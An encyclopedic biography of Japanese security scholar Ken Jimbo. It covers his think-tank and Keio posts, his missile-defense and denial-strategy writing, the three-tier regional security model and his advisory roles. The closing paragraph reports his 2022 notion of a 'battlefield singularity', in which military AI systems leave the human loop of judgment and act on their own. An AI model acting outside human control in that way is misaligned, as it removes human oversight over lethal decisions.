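# Ken Jimbo: career of a Japanese security policy scholar

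## Education and first research posts, 1992–2009

Ken Jimbo (神保謙, born 1974) is a Japanese scholar of international security who works on Japan's defense policy, its alliance with the United States and security in the Asia-Pacific. As of 2026, he is a professor in the Faculty of Policy Management at Keio University's Shonan Fujisawa Campus (SFC), and the university also lists him in its Graduate School of Media and Governance. He is a managing director of the International House of Japan, a Tokyo foundation for international exchange and policy research, and president of the Asia Pacific Initiative, a think tank that now belongs to the foundation. He already held both posts when he published *Japan's future security lies in a 'denial and competition' strategy* (2023). Since April 2026 he has also co-directed the foundation's Research Institute for Advanced Innovation and GeoStrategy, which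 works on advanced technology and national security.

### Japanese security policy and its outside advisers

Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes. The Self-Defense Forces exist because the government reads the article as allowing Japan to defend itself. For decades the government also held that the constitution ruled out collective self-defense, meaning military help to another state when Japan itself has not been attacked. Japan relied for much of its other defense needs on the United States, which keeps forces at Japanese bases and extends its nuclear deterrent over the country. Rust Deming, in *Japan's Constitution and Defense Policy*, observed around 2004 that Japanese politicians no longer considered it taboo to discuss an amendment, though few leaders wanted Japan to become an independent strategic actor. The government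 later changed policy by reinterpreting the constitution rather than amending it. The Takshashila Institution's *Journey of Japan's Defence Transformation* (2026) traces current policy to a new reading of collective self-defense in 2014, security legislation in 2015, the National Security Strategy of 2022 and the military build-up that followed it. Jimbo's early writing predates these changes, and he treated the ban on collective self-defense as a practical constraint on what the alliance could do.

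Officials long made Japan's security policy largely among themselves. *From The JDA To The MoD* (2007), by Jimbo and Yuki Tatsumi, describes how the Foreign Ministry took the lead during the Cold War, while the Defense Agency ran the Self-Defense Forces and dealt with the towns around military bases. Outside experts contributed mainly through panels that prime ministers convened on particular questions. One panel delivered the Higuchi report to Prime Minister Tomiichi Murayama in August 1994 and recommended that Japan acquire its own means of countering ballistic missiles. Another, the Council on Security and Defense Capabilities (2004), supported by Cabinet Secretariat staff, proposed a new security strategy after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Shinzo Abe set up two more in 2006, one on a National Security Council and one on intelligence. These panels let academics advise the government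 but gave them no lasting place in it, a difference that was central to Jimbo's early career.

### Study at Keio and the date of the doctorate

Jimbo earned all his degrees at SFC. According to researchmap, Japan's national database of researchers, he was an undergraduate from April 1992 to March 1996, a master's student until March 1998 and a doctoral student from April 1998 to March 2004. His first degree was in the Faculty of Policy Management, where he now teaches, and he did his graduate work in Media and Governance.

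He began publishing as a master's student. According to Keio University's list of his books, he wrote the second chapter of a volume of essays from the Yomiuri newspaper company's prize for new commentators, which the company published in March 1997. The chapter's title translates roughly as "Examining the Japan-US security system through the argument that it is unnecessary: rebuilding Japan-US security from Japan." The alliance's original purpose, countering the Soviet threat, had gone, and critics in Japan could ask what it was still for. Jimbo used their case to test the arrangement, and the second half of his title suggests reform on Japanese initiative rather than a plain defense of the status quo. The essay was timely because the two governments had issued a joint declaration on security in April 1996 that gave the alliance a post-Cold War rationale, and they were revising the guidelines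 for their military cooperation. In September 1999 he followed the essay with a 41-page article on the alliance and China from 1972 to 1998, which Keio University lists in a journal of its graduate school of law.

Sources disagree about when Jimbo received his doctorate. A short biography printed with Keio University's 2009 SFC interview, *The Japanese Policy Making in the Changing Times*, dates it to 2003. According to Keio's researcher database, he left the doctoral program in March 2004 with his coursework complete and received the degree in March 2005. researchmap also gives March 2005. In the humanities and social sciences, students commonly earn the required credits, leave, and finish the dissertation afterwards, a departure known in Japanese as 単位取得退学.

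The later date, 2005, has better support. Both databases give a month, and their dates are in a plausible order, whereas a 2003 doctorate would mean Jimbo was still enrolled as a doctoral student after earning the degree. The databases may not be independent, because such entries often come from the researcher or from shared data, but only the one-line biography supports 2003. If 2005 is right, Jimbo had already left his first two think-tank posts when he received the degree.

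### Two think tanks, 1999–2004

In July 1999 Jimbo joined the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), a foreign policy think tank in Tokyo, as a research fellow in its center for Asia-Pacific studies. He stayed until March 2003. In the 2009 interview with Keio University, he said he had seen how close American think tanks and universities were to policy decisions and wanted a similar community in Japan. He said Japanese policy came out of talks between politicians and bureaucrats, and academic discussion had no place in the process. That was somewhat too strong, since his own history of missile defense, written at JIIA, includes the Higuchi report and its recommendation.

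From April 2003 to December 2004 he was director of research at the Japan Forum on International Relations, another Tokyo policy institute. He had to raise operating funds from companies in 2003, when the Japanese economy was weak, and he recalled learning that an institute cannot separate its management from its research. He said he moved to a university because he wanted to take part in policy making and not "just function as a 'manager.'"

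The Forum's output in those months shows the kind of policy work around him, though nothing identifies him as its author. The Japan Forum on International Relations' *東アジア経済共同体構想と日本の役割* (2003), on an East Asian economic community and Japan's role, came from a policy committee whose lead drafter was Haruki Yoshida. Under its timetable, East Asian governments would put the plan into a draft treaty by 2005, while Japan, South Korea and Singapore went ahead with a free trade area. The treaty would take effect in 2007, and by 2015 the members would merge their separate trade agreements and form a customs union. Jimbo later returned to the politics of such a community at Keio.

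### Missile defense and deterrence, 2002–2003

His most substantial early work concerns ballistic missile defense. He and Takashi Kawakami wrote a chapter on the subject for a June 2002 JIIA book edited by Satoshi Morimoto. Jimbo then revised it under his own name as *弾道ミサイル防衛（BMD）と日米同盟* ("Ballistic missile defense and the Japan-US alliance"), adding mainly to the parts on the Bush administration and future policy. The argument about future policy can therefore be attributed to him with more confidence than the history, which was joint work.

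Jimbo divided the history into three periods. From 1985 to 1993, companies did most of the research, first under President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative and then in a study of the western Pacific that cost the American government about $8.5 million. That study simulated a limited North Korean attack with Nodong-1 missiles. With Patriot interceptors alone, 46.6 percent of the missiles got through; adding a second, higher layer of interceptors cut this to 33 percent. From 1993 to 1998, after North Korea tested a Nodong over the Sea of Japan, the two governments studied the technology together, but Japan insisted that doing research did not mean it had decided to deploy. The third period began with North Korea's launch in August 1998. Japan agreed to joint technical research on a ship-launched interceptor and budgeted 962 million yen for four of its components, but left development and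 deployment as separate decisions.

Jimbo's own contribution was to ask how Japan should make those later decisions. In May 2001 President George W. Bush had called for deterrence that combined offensive and defensive forces, and in June 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Jimbo argued that Japan could no longer treat missile defense as a purchase of equipment. He separated two tasks. "Strategic coordination" meant agreeing with Washington on threats, costs, technical feasibility and regional effects. "Alliance management" meant settling who detects a launch, who commands, how American and Japanese equipment connects, and how Japan's three services operate together. The second task was awkward because Japan depended on American satellites for early warning, and its navy and air force would each run a different layer of the defense. He proposed that Japan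 base its decisions on criteria modeled on President Clinton's: technical feasibility, the missile threat, cost against benefit, and relations with other states, above all China.

The chapter's central strategic idea is deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail, rather than by threatening punishment. Jimbo reasoned that North Korean missiles were inaccurate and useful mainly for frightening the Japanese public during a crisis, so a defense that reduced that fear would be worth having even if some missiles got through. He cited the Patriot missiles in Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, which he believed reassured the population regardless of their reliability. The same defense would protect American bases in Japan, so an enemy could not keep US forces out of a regional war by threatening those bases.

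Critics in Japan replied that the technology was unproven and expensive, that its supporters exaggerated the threat, and that deployment would start an arms race. In *A Japanese Perspective on Missile Defense and Strategic Coordination*, published in *The Nonproliferation Review*, Jimbo (2002) acknowledged that these arguments had wide support. He answered that an opponent normally builds more missiles to make up for a defense, but may look for another course if it rates the defense highly and cannot afford to keep up. He also argued that doing without defenses carried a risk, because South Korea, which had declined the American program, was planning longer-range missiles.

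This answer requires a more effective shield than the argument about reassurance does. A shield that lets some missiles through may calm a population, but it gives an opponent little reason to stop building more. The two texts also differ on arms control. In the Japanese chapter, Jimbo thought deployment was unlikely to lead directly to an agreement, since missiles and interceptors are hard to trade against each other. In the English article, he suggested that Japan could offer to limit deployment in return for Chinese limits on missiles. In both, he thought Japan's leverage was greatest before deployment. For example, if China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, it would have to explain why a Japanese shield troubled it.

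The English article also deals more fully with collective self-defense. Some American plans involved hitting a missile while its engines were still burning, when it is easy to find but its destination may be unknown. A Japanese ship might then shoot down a missile bound only for the United States, which the Japanese government's interpretation of the constitution forbade. Gen Nakatani, the defense minister, said in June 2001 that Japan would stay out of any program that violated that interpretation. Jimbo weighed this problem against the advantages of early interception. Ships could intercept North Korean missiles from the sea but could not reach Russian and Chinese missiles launched from deep inland, so neither country would need to fear for its deterrent.

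China remained his largest worry. He cited estimates that it had about 70 intermediate-range missiles that could reach Japan and neighboring countries, and some 350 short-range missiles, mostly facing Taiwan. He concluded that Washington and Beijing should recognize mutual deterrence despite their unequal arsenals, and that working toward this was a long-term task for the alliance.

Jimbo had written that Japan had roughly ten years to decide on developing and deploying missile defense. The government moved faster than he had expected, deciding in December 2003 to introduce a system (Kaneda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2007, *Japan's Missile Defense*).

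That same month the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, published *Japan's Nuclear Option*, with a chapter by Jimbo called "Rethinking Japanese Security: New Concepts in Deterrence and Defense." The book came out of a joint US-Japan task force on whether Japan might build nuclear weapons. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, the book concluded that Japan was unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. Jimbo's subject is closely related to that question because an ally that feels safer under the American nuclear umbrella has less reason to want a bomb of its own. In the 2002 article he had argued that missile defense could supplement the umbrella and weaken the motives of other states in the region to acquire nuclear weapons.

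### Fixed-term posts at Keio, 2005–2009

Jimbo returned to SFC in April 2005 as a fixed-term, full-time lecturer and became an associate professor in April 2007, on a fixed term that ran to March 2009. English versions of his record call the lectureship an assistant professorship. A biography in Takenaka's interview with him, *Japan Rethinking Its Security Policy*, gives 2008 as the start of his "current position" as professor, but according to Keio's dates he was still a fixed-term associate professor then and became a full professor later.

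At the campus, he found some of what he had missed at the institutes. He taught distance-learning classes that linked students in Japan, China and South Korea, and he credited SFC's internet engineers with making the classes possible. He also served on a board of the government's Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy that examined "Japan's 21st Century Vision."

Regional cooperation now took up more of his writing. According to a fuller list from Keio University, in 2003 he had contributed to a book on multilateral security in the Asia-Pacific and written a chapter on the same subject for a book about China and East Asia. In October 2005 he joined the economist Shujiro Urata and Akiko Fukushima in a published discussion of why the idea of an "East Asian community" had gained attention. Governments had been moving toward one for several years. The National Institute for Defense Studies (2005),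 the Defense Agency's research arm, traced the process from the November 1999 summit of ASEAN+3, which joins the Southeast Asian states with Japan, China and South Korea, to talk of a wider East Asian summit a year later. "An Emerging East Asian Community?: The Political Process of Regionalism in East Asia," his chapter in *An East Asian Community and the United States* (December 2007), dealt with politics, whereas the Forum's 2003 proposal had laid out treaties and dates.

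He contributed a chapter to another Stimson Center book, *Japan's New Defense Establishment* (March 2007), alongside Tatsumi and Andrew Oros. The chapter, "From 'Double-Track' to 'Convergence,'" combines his regional and defense interests. It discusses Japan's defense policy together with the security architecture then taking shape in the Asia-Pacific, meaning the combination of alliances, partnerships and forums through which the region manages its security. The two tracks are most likely the US alliance and multilateral cooperation, which he had earlier written about separately. Regional security architecture was also the subject of his later book.

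Japan's Defense Agency became a full ministry on January 9, 2007, and two weeks later Jimbo and Tatsumi assessed the change in a newsletter article that the Stimson Center (2007) republished. They welcomed it as long overdue. The new ministry could submit its own bills and negotiate its own budget, but they doubted that it could yet make strategy. They considered its planned strategic planning office far too small, and they thought the ministry needed bureaus for regional security and more officials with policy expertise. Poor coordination with the Foreign Ministry had at times stalled talks with Washington over American forces in Japan. They also wanted civilian officials to work with military officers as partners, since the old practice of "keeping the SDF down" made little sense once Japan was sending its forces abroad.

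In the 2009 interview, Jimbo applied his point about expertise to universities. He wanted a Japanese "revolving door" through which SFC academics would enter government, in the secretariat of a National Security Council, take part in policy making, and return to teach what they had learned. Abe had tried to create such a council, but his successor, Yasuo Fukuda, dropped the plan. Japan eventually set one up, and Jimbo became an adviser to its secretariat in 2018.

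## Keio, the Canon Institute and government advice, 2009–2020

Jimbo stayed at Keio as an associate professor when his fixed term ended in March 2009. He became a full professor in the Faculty of Policy Management in 2018, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute where he is now an associate fellow. His researchmap entry for the professorship begins in April 2018, the same month he became an adviser to the National Security Secretariat.

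His courses reflect his research. For the 2025 academic year, Keio lists him as teaching security policy, a course on the societies of Asia and Oceania, an undergraduate seminar and a master's seminar. He has also taught regional strategy in Northeast Asia and supervised graduation projects. The university's English-language record also lists a course on globalization and regional change.

### Think-tank fellowships and visiting posts

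Since 2011 Jimbo has combined his Keio post with a fellowship at the Canon Institute for Global Studies (CIGS). The private non-profit think tank was founded in December 2008 to mark the 70th anniversary of the camera and office-equipment maker Canon, according to a 2021 CIGS leaflet. Its foreign and security policy unit studies what responsibilities Japan should take on in Asia and the world. Since 2009 the unit has also run policy simulations to improve how Japan makes and carries out policy, according to an October 2025 CIGS report.

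Chatham House lists Jimbo as a senior research fellow at CIGS from 2011 to 2025, and in its foreign and security policy unit from 2026. Researchmap gives matching dates, with the first post ending in December 2025 and the second starting in January 2026. He changed position but did not leave, so the biographies that still list CIGS are correct. Some call him an "adjunct" fellow, which suits a post he holds alongside a professorship. None of them mentions a project he led there, so the unit's general purpose is the best guide to his work at CIGS.

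His research is better documented at the Tokyo Foundation, another private policy institute, where he was already a research fellow when Keio University interviewed him in September 2009. From April 2009 he led a team of six studying Asia's changing security arrangements. The team produced a report in August 2010 and a second, *日本の対中安全保障戦略* ("Japan's security strategy toward China"), in June 2011. He later became a senior research fellow, the title given in Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Ken Jimbo*, a biography from his years as an associate professor. It is unclear when this fellowship ended. The Tokyo Foundation's *Ken Jimbo*, a profile last updated in November 2024, lists him as a senior fellow but also as an associate professor, six years after his promotion from that post. Chatham House lists only a later term as a nonresident senior fellow, from 2025 to 2026.

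Jimbo also held three visiting posts in Asia. He was a visiting researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore from April to July 2012, and a visiting associate professor in Japan studies at National Chengchi University in Taiwan from February to June 2015. While he was in Taiwan, the Asia-Pacific studies journal *問題と研究* published a 28-page peer-reviewed article by him. From April 2019 to March 2020 he was a visiting professor of political science at Thammasat University in Thailand.

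### The three-tier model of regional security

In December 2011 Jimbo and the Tokyo Foundation published a 164-page book whose title translates as "The security architecture of the Asia-Pacific: the three-tier structure of regional security." It followed the team's August 2010 report, *アジア太平洋の地域安全保障アーキテクチャ*, which sets out the model in full. Jimbo credited the three-tier method to Ryo Sahashi, a team member then at Kanagawa University, who had presented it in a 2009 working paper, *Conceptualising the three-tier approach to analyse the security arrangements in the Asia-Pacific*. Jimbo wrote the opening chapter, which defines the concept, explains why it had become necessary and applies it to the stages of a conflict.

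In a 2002 essay for JIIA, Jimbo listed three disagreements that kept Asian governments from a common security system: whether alliances stabilized the region or divided it, how much to expect from multilateral cooperation, and who would gain most from shared rules on arms. In Jimbo (2009), *アジア太平洋の安全保障構造（architecture）試論*, an essay on the region's security structure, he described alliances, smaller groupings and region-wide forums as layers of one structure.

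Jimbo thought the usual account in 2010 left out much of what governments had begun doing since 2001. That account had two layers, American alliances to deal with the danger of war and multilateral meetings to build trust. But American allies were also forming ties with one another, as Japan and Australia did in a 2007 declaration, and states were cooperating on single problems regardless of region. By December 2009, for example, 95 countries supported the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, but by his count only eight of them were in Asia. In the model, this kind of cooperation has its own tier.

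| Tier | What it contains | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| First | US alliances with Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and Thailand; newer ties among these allies and with partners such as India and Singapore | Deters war and responds to it |
| Second | Cooperation on particular problems, such as disasters, piracy, terrorism, epidemics and weapons proliferation | Brings together states that share a concern and can act on it |
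| Third | Region-wide bodies such as the ASEAN Regional Forum, ASEAN+3 and the East Asia Summit | Promotes dialogue, openness and trust, without joint military action |

Jimbo defined the architecture as the overall structure formed by alliances, functional cooperation, region-wide cooperation and the relations among them, with the distribution of power as its basic component. William Tow and Brendan Taylor, two scholars in Australia, required an architecture to be "overarching, coherent and comprehensive." Jimbo objected that coherence implies a designer, and Asia had none. Its states pursued conflicting aims, and the balance of power among them kept changing. He wanted a concept that described the region as it was and could accommodate those conflicts.

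The tiers depend on one another unequally. Only the first can respond to a serious military crisis, because the other two cannot organize a major military operation. When deterrence keeps such conflicts under control, governments do most of their daily business in the second and third tiers, because alliances are poorly suited to dealing with epidemics or smuggling. In situations between peace and war, all three tiers operate at once and may support or obstruct each other. Allies also pass on skills that help the second tier, and practical work on matters such as disaster relief gives the third tier's forums concrete tasks.

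Relations between the first and third tiers are more difficult. Takeshi Yuzawa, another member of the team, found that the two compete. As Washington strengthened its alliances in response to China's military growth, distrust between the two powers held back the ASEAN Regional Forum. Jimbo allowed that concern about China might also lead more governments to join regional talks. In *アジア太平洋の地域安全保障アーキテクチャと日米同盟*, a 2011 chapter on the alliance's place in the architecture, he called the Japan-US alliance a public good because every state in the region, including China, had prospered under the peace it helped to keep. Chinese scholars rejected this description, and he partly agreed, conceding that the alliance is exclusive and competitive toward a state that is party to a dispute. His claim therefore holds only while disputes stay under control, and China had reason to doubt it over Taiwan.

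North Korea's nuclear program shows how the tiers work together. The first tier is the American alliances with Japan and South Korea. The three governments had linked these in the late 1990s through a group that coordinated their policy toward the North. The alliances deter an attack, but they exclude China. The Six-Party Talks, which began in August 2003, brought in China, Russia and North Korea, and the 2010 report places them in the second tier. In a statement of September 2005, North Korea promised to give up all its nuclear weapons and programs, but it tested nuclear devices in October 2006 and May 2009. Jimbo still saw value in the talks because the parties could return to them and to the 2005 statement. When North Korea boycotted the talks, the ASEAN Regional Forum's annual meeting, in the third tier, gave the other governments another place to negotiate with it or pressure it. He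 was too hopeful that the parties would return, since the talks did not resume in the following decade.

The case also exposes a weakness in the classification. The second tier groups arrangements by problem and the third by region, so talks about one problem among neighboring states fit both. In his 2011 chapter, Jimbo moved the Six-Party Talks to the third tier, as a forum for part of the region. He also moved Cobra Gold, a multinational exercise that the United States and Thailand lead, from the second tier to the first. A possible reason for moving the talks appears in the Tokyo Foundation's *Asia-Pacific Security Architecture* (2010), an English summary of the report. Yasuyo Sakata, who wrote the chapter on Northeast Asia, found no third tier there and suggested that the talks could help create one.

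The report ended with seven proposals, including closer security ties with Australia, South Korea and the Philippines, a strategy of drawing China into the architecture, and adoption of the three-tier concept as official Japanese policy. The summary gave priority to the second tier as the most realistic place to start. One proposal was to make that tier a main axis of Japan's security policy and give Southeast Asian states more help in building their own capabilities. Jimbo returned to capacity building in a 2015 Stimson Center chapter on joint work by Japan, the United States and Australia, according to Keio University's list of his books.

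Jimbo had based this priority on his view that war over Taiwan had become much less likely in the previous ten years, which left room for cooperation with China. In September 2010, a month after the report, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim, and China restricted exports of rare earths. The team's June 2011 report on China opened with these events and named three aims: integration, balancing and deterrence. The change in priorities fits the model, in which the first tier matters more as the risk of conflict rises.

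### The Democratic Party's foreign policy

Jimbo developed the model while the Democratic Party of Japan was in power. The party took office in September 2009, after more than half a century of almost unbroken Liberal Democratic Party rule, and lost power in December 2012. In the same volume as Jimbo's 2011 chapter, Tomohito Shinoda recalled that the Democratic Party's manifesto promised a "close and equal" alliance with the United States and an independent diplomatic strategy. The new prime minister, Yukio Hatoyama, wanted an East Asian community and a common Asian currency, and expected regional integration to help resolve military build-ups and territorial disputes. In April 2010 Jimbo published an article in the magazine *東亜* that examined the East Asian community through the idea of a security architecture.

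After the party's defeat, the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, a think tank that later became the Asia Pacific Initiative, studied what had gone wrong and published a book in Japanese in September 2013. Jimbo wrote the chapter on diplomacy and security, which described a government that moved from idealism to a realistic line. The English edition, which Yoichi Funabashi and Koichi Nakano edited for Routledge in 2016, translates this as "From Idealism to Pragmatism."

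Events support the description. Hatoyama had wanted to move the US Marine air station at Futenma out of Okinawa, but in May 2010 he accepted a site elsewhere on the island and resigned soon afterwards. In December 2010 his successor, Naoto Kan, adopted defense guidelines that shifted attention to Japan's southwestern islands. In December 2011 Yoshihiko Noda's government relaxed the limits on arms exports. American pressure and the dispute with China probably contributed as much to this change as any new thinking inside the party.

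On July 3, 2015, Jimbo received an Incentive Award (奨励賞) in the eleventh Nakasone Yasuhiro Awards, partly for the study. It is the only prize in his researchmap record. The Nakasone Peace Institute's *Recipients of the Eleventh Nakasone Yasuhiro Award* cites the chapter, his work for several research institutes and his membership of government panels, but gives most weight to his writing and speaking in English about security. The Japanese citation likewise credits him with explaining Japan's security policy abroad. Neither version mentions the three-tier model.

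### Government advisory posts

Jimbo held four advisory posts in this period. His institutional biographies list their titles and dates but do not describe his advice or name the officials who appointed him. He kept his university job throughout, and none of the posts gave him authority to decide policy.

The first two began in 2013. In November of that year, Jimbo joined the Foreign Ministry's policy evaluation advisory group. Japanese law requires ministries to assess their own policies using outside expertise, and the group's members comment on the Foreign Ministry's assessments. They review programs across the ministry, so membership does not link Jimbo to any particular policy. Keio University lists his term as ending in December 2015, but a researchmap entry with the same starting month has no end date.

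The second post, from April 2013 according to Keio, was on a study group of the Defense Ministry's Cyber Defense Council. The ministry set up the council in July 2013 with about ten defense companies to share information on cyberattacks and train together against them. If Keio's date is right, the study group started before the council and may have helped prepare for it. Keio lists his membership as continuing, but the researchmap entry that is probably for the same post ends in March 2015.

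The most senior of the four posts was at the National Security Secretariat, from April 2018 to March 2020. English sources call him either a senior or a special adviser, and his Japanese title, 顧問, is the usual one for an experienced outsider whom an organization consults. The Secretariat, which opened in January 2014, prepares business for the National Security Council and coordinates the ministries on security policy. Jimbo's appointment was a looser arrangement than the "revolving door" he had proposed in 2009. He became a full professor in the month it began and was also a visiting professor in Thailand during its second year. He may have worked with the Secretariat before 2018, because the Panthéon-Sorbonne biography already lists it among the bodies he had advised.

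The main document under review during his term was the National Defense Program Guidelines, which set the direction of Japan's defense forces. The government replaced them in December 2018. The first National Security Strategy, from 2013, was also under discussion outside government. JIIA (2020) reported that its study group had submitted recommendations on both, citing North Korea's missiles, China's conduct and changes in American alliance policy. Jimbo's term overlapped with the drafting of the guidelines, but no source connects him with their content. He left the month before the Secretariat added its economic division, its best-known later expansion, which Kamiya dates to April 2020 in *On Economic Security*.

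His publications show his views at the time more clearly, though he may have advised officials differently. In the magazine *Wedge* in August 2018, he examined the exchange of denuclearization for security guarantees that Washington and Pyongyang were negotiating, and urged readers to prepare for renewed tension. In March 2019 he warned in the same magazine of the risks of denuclearizing in stages while North Korea's possession of nuclear weapons became an accepted fact. In a chapter published that June, he traced China's move from "minimum deterrence," which relies on a small nuclear force, to "assured retaliation," which requires a force that can survive a first strike and hit back.

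In 2020 he became an adviser at the Defense Ministry. The International House of Japan's *Ken Jimbo* calls him Special Advisor to the Minister of Defense, while the Japanese title, 防衛省参与, refers to the ministry. Ministries give the title 参与 to outside experts they consult. The exact dates are uncertain, but this may be the unnamed committee post listed in researchmap from August to October 2020. If so, he served for about three months and was in the post when Nobuo Kishi succeeded Taro Kono as minister that September.

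Missile defense was then the ministry's most urgent problem. In June 2020 the government had abandoned Aegis Ashore, a planned land-based interceptor system, and it was debating what should replace it and whether Japan should acquire the means to strike missile sites abroad. There is no public evidence that Jimbo advised on either question, though he would have been a natural person to consult, having written since 2002 about how Japan should make such choices.

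## The International House of Japan and research on military technology, 2020–2026

After advising the Defense Ministry in 2020, Jimbo returned to running think tanks, which he had stopped doing at the end of 2004. He joined the Asia Pacific Initiative (API) on January 1, 2021, as executive director of the Japan-U.S. Military Statesmen Forum (MSF), according to API's *Prof. JIMBO Ken joins API as MSF Executive Director* (2021). The forum was a dialogue among retired senior officers of the two countries. He kept his Keio professorship.

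### The merger and Jimbo's titles

Jimbo already knew API, which the journalist Yoichi Funabashi had founded in September 2011 as the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation. The foundation had published Jimbo's chapter on the Democratic Party's foreign policy. It became API in July 2017 and widened its work to the Asia-Pacific.

On February 28, 2022, API and the International House of Japan (IHJ) announced that they would merge. IHJ, much the older of the two, was created in 1952 with support from the Rockefeller Foundation and other private donors, and was known for intellectual and cultural exchange. The two organizations said that both already worked on international relations and governance and that a merger would strengthen their operations (International House of Japan, 2022). The merger took effect on July 1, 2022, and the merged foundation kept IHJ's name and took over API's rights and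 obligations. IHJ still uses API's name as a brand for its programs on international relations and geopolitics, and on social systems, governance and innovation.

Jimbo joined IHJ's leadership on the day of the merger. The International House of Japan's *Dr. Ken JIMBO joins I-House as Managing Director in charge of Programs* (2022) lists three titles for him: managing director in charge of programs, representative director, and president of API. Under Japanese law, a representative director can act on a foundation's behalf, for example by signing contracts. "In charge of programs" described his duties, and IHJ's leadership page had dropped the phrase by October 2024. The page then listed him as "Managing Director (Representative Director)" and president of API, titles he still held in 2026. Biographies that call him Managing Director of Programs refer to the same post. When he took the post,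 he said he wanted to combine IHJ's building and cultural programs with API's policy research and make IHJ a global think tank.

On the same day, IHJ created the Institute of Geoeconomics (IOG), which studies how states use economic means for strategic ends. IOG took over API's projects on international relations, regional studies and geopolitics. The heads of the banking group MUFG, the drinks company Suntory and the electronics company NEC launched the institute, according to IHJ's announcement of it (2022). An API survey in December 2021 had found that Japanese companies were struggling to balance business against security as the United States and China drew apart. IOG planned to train "chief geoeconomics officers" for such companies. Jimbo oversees IHJ's programs and publishes commentary through IOG, but he does not direct it.

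| Body | What it is | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|
| API | A think tank until June 2022; since then, IHJ's brand for policy programs | Jimbo, president since July 2022 |
| IOG | A research institute on geoeconomics, set up in July 2022 as an API program | Kazuto Suzuki, University of Tokyo |
| RAIS | The Research Institute for Advanced Innovation and GeoStrategy, which IHJ announced in April 2026 | Tomoyuki Furutani and Jimbo, co-directors |

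### Denial and the 2022 security documents

Jimbo's writing in these years followed a rapid change in Japan's defense policy. It began with a review of the Abe government's foreign policy, published in January 2022. He had advised that government's National Security Secretariat, so he had inside knowledge of how the government worked but was not a detached judge of its results.

Jimbo's fullest account of what Japan should do next is *日本の防衛政策の課題* ("Issues in Japan's defense policy"), a paper he gave in October 2022 to the Fiscal System Council, which advises the finance minister. The government was then deciding how far to raise defense spending. Jimbo wrote that Japan had long been able to assume overwhelming American military superiority, but that China's aircraft, ships, missiles and cyber forces had put this in doubt because they could keep American forces out of the region or hamper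 their operations there. He argued that Japan had to plan for a war in which neither it nor the United States controlled the surrounding sea and air.

He illustrated the problem with a table of defense budgets. China spent just under twice as much as Japan in 2010 and about five times as much in 2020. He projected that China would spend about nine and a half times as much by 2030 if it kept spending 1.9 percent of its economic output on defense and Japan kept spending 0.9 percent. Even by spending 2 percent, the goal the government adopted that December, Japan could not have matched China's budget.

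Jimbo again proposed deterrence by denial, now in a broader form. For the navy, he called it "active denial" and wanted smaller multipurpose escort ships, more submarines and unmanned underwater craft, and better defenses against submarines and mines. The army would place long-range missiles on land and move quickly to the southwestern islands. The air force would protect its bases against attack and prepare to fly from scattered sites. Extra missiles are less effective against these measures than against the missile shield he had favored in 2002, because the measures can inflict heavy losses on an invading force even when some missiles get through.

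He also proposed that Japan spend more on runways, ports, power supplies and underground facilities at American bases. Most of its contribution went to barracks, housing, welfare and utilities. He thought the allies should consider placing American intermediate-range missiles in the region. If Japan were to host them, this would be among his most politically difficult proposals, because the government would need communities willing to live beside likely targets.

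The paper supported a large budget increase on the condition that the Self-Defense Forces retire outdated equipment, drop projects that gave poor value and buy more efficiently. Jimbo listed seven priorities, from long-range missiles and unmanned systems to supplies and resilience. The cabinet adopted the same seven in the National Defense Strategy of December 2022. The Defense Ministry had already organized its budget request around them that summer, so the match is not evidence of Jimbo's influence.

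The cabinet approved the strategy that month along with the National Security Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. The three security documents committed Japan to acquiring "counterstrike" weapons that could hit missile sites abroad. In his January 2023 article on the documents, Jimbo argued that Japan's future security lay in a strategy of "denial and competition." The October paper had covered both, dealing with war plans as well as the longer contest for partners, technology and arms markets.

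Jimbo severely criticized Japan's record on arms exports. He wrote that under the 2014 rules Japan had started no joint development projects and had failed to sell submarines to Australia, patrol aircraft to Britain and radars to Thailand. The one success was a radar sale to the Philippines. He blamed high costs, weak lobbying and a poor ability to adapt products for foreign buyers. By June 2026 the government had abolished a rule that limited exports to five categories, including rescue, transport and surveillance equipment, but this does not solve the problems of cost and adaptation that Jimbo had identified. Suzuki, the director of IOG, argued that month that exports would also help Japan in a crisis, because countries with compatible equipment could send it drones and ammunition.

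### Nuclear deterrence and the 2026 articles

Jimbo wrote a chapter on economic security, IOG's main field, in 2024 and one on nuclear sharing and extended deterrence in 2025. Extended deterrence is the formal term for the American nuclear umbrella. Nuclear sharing is a NATO practice in which the United States keeps some of its nuclear bombs in allied countries, whose aircraft could deliver them in war. Keio University also lists a July 2024 lecture by Jimbo on deterrence theory, extended deterrence and their use in policy, given to the Self-Defense Forces' command and staff course.

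Nuclear sharing on the NATO model would conflict with Japan's three non-nuclear principles, under which it does not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. The third principle is now in dispute. At a meeting of the prime minister's expert panel on security in June 2026, one member wanted to revise that principle, and another thought it could be revised if Washington considered this necessary. A third member thought the panel should leave the principles alone and discuss deterrence separately.

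In December 2025, Jimbo spoke at the Japan National Press Club on the "survival-threatening situation," the legal category created in 2015 under which Japan may use force to help another country. The category partly resolves the problem of collective self-defense he had raised in 2002. It had become controversial the month before, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that an attack on Taiwan could qualify, prompting a protest from China.

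His Institute of Geoeconomics (IOG) article "Takaichi's Strengths and the Need for 'Strategic Signaling'" is probably the IOG briefing that researchmap dates to January 7, 2026. He credited Takaichi with a very fast start in diplomacy and called for more deliberate signals to other governments. Stating an exact threshold for war limits a government's choices, but if the government stays vague, an opponent may doubt that it will act. He then published in the *Nikkei* newspaper in February, and in the journal *外交* and the first issue of *ASAN Security Quarterly* in March.

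### Unmanned systems and AI in defense

Jimbo's most specific statement about AI also comes from the October 2022 paper. He wrote that military systems had so far kept a human in the "loop of judgment," but that as AI and robotics advanced, the systems might leave that loop, act on their own and even fight other robots. He called this possibility the "battlefield singularity" and neither welcomed it nor proposed limits on it.

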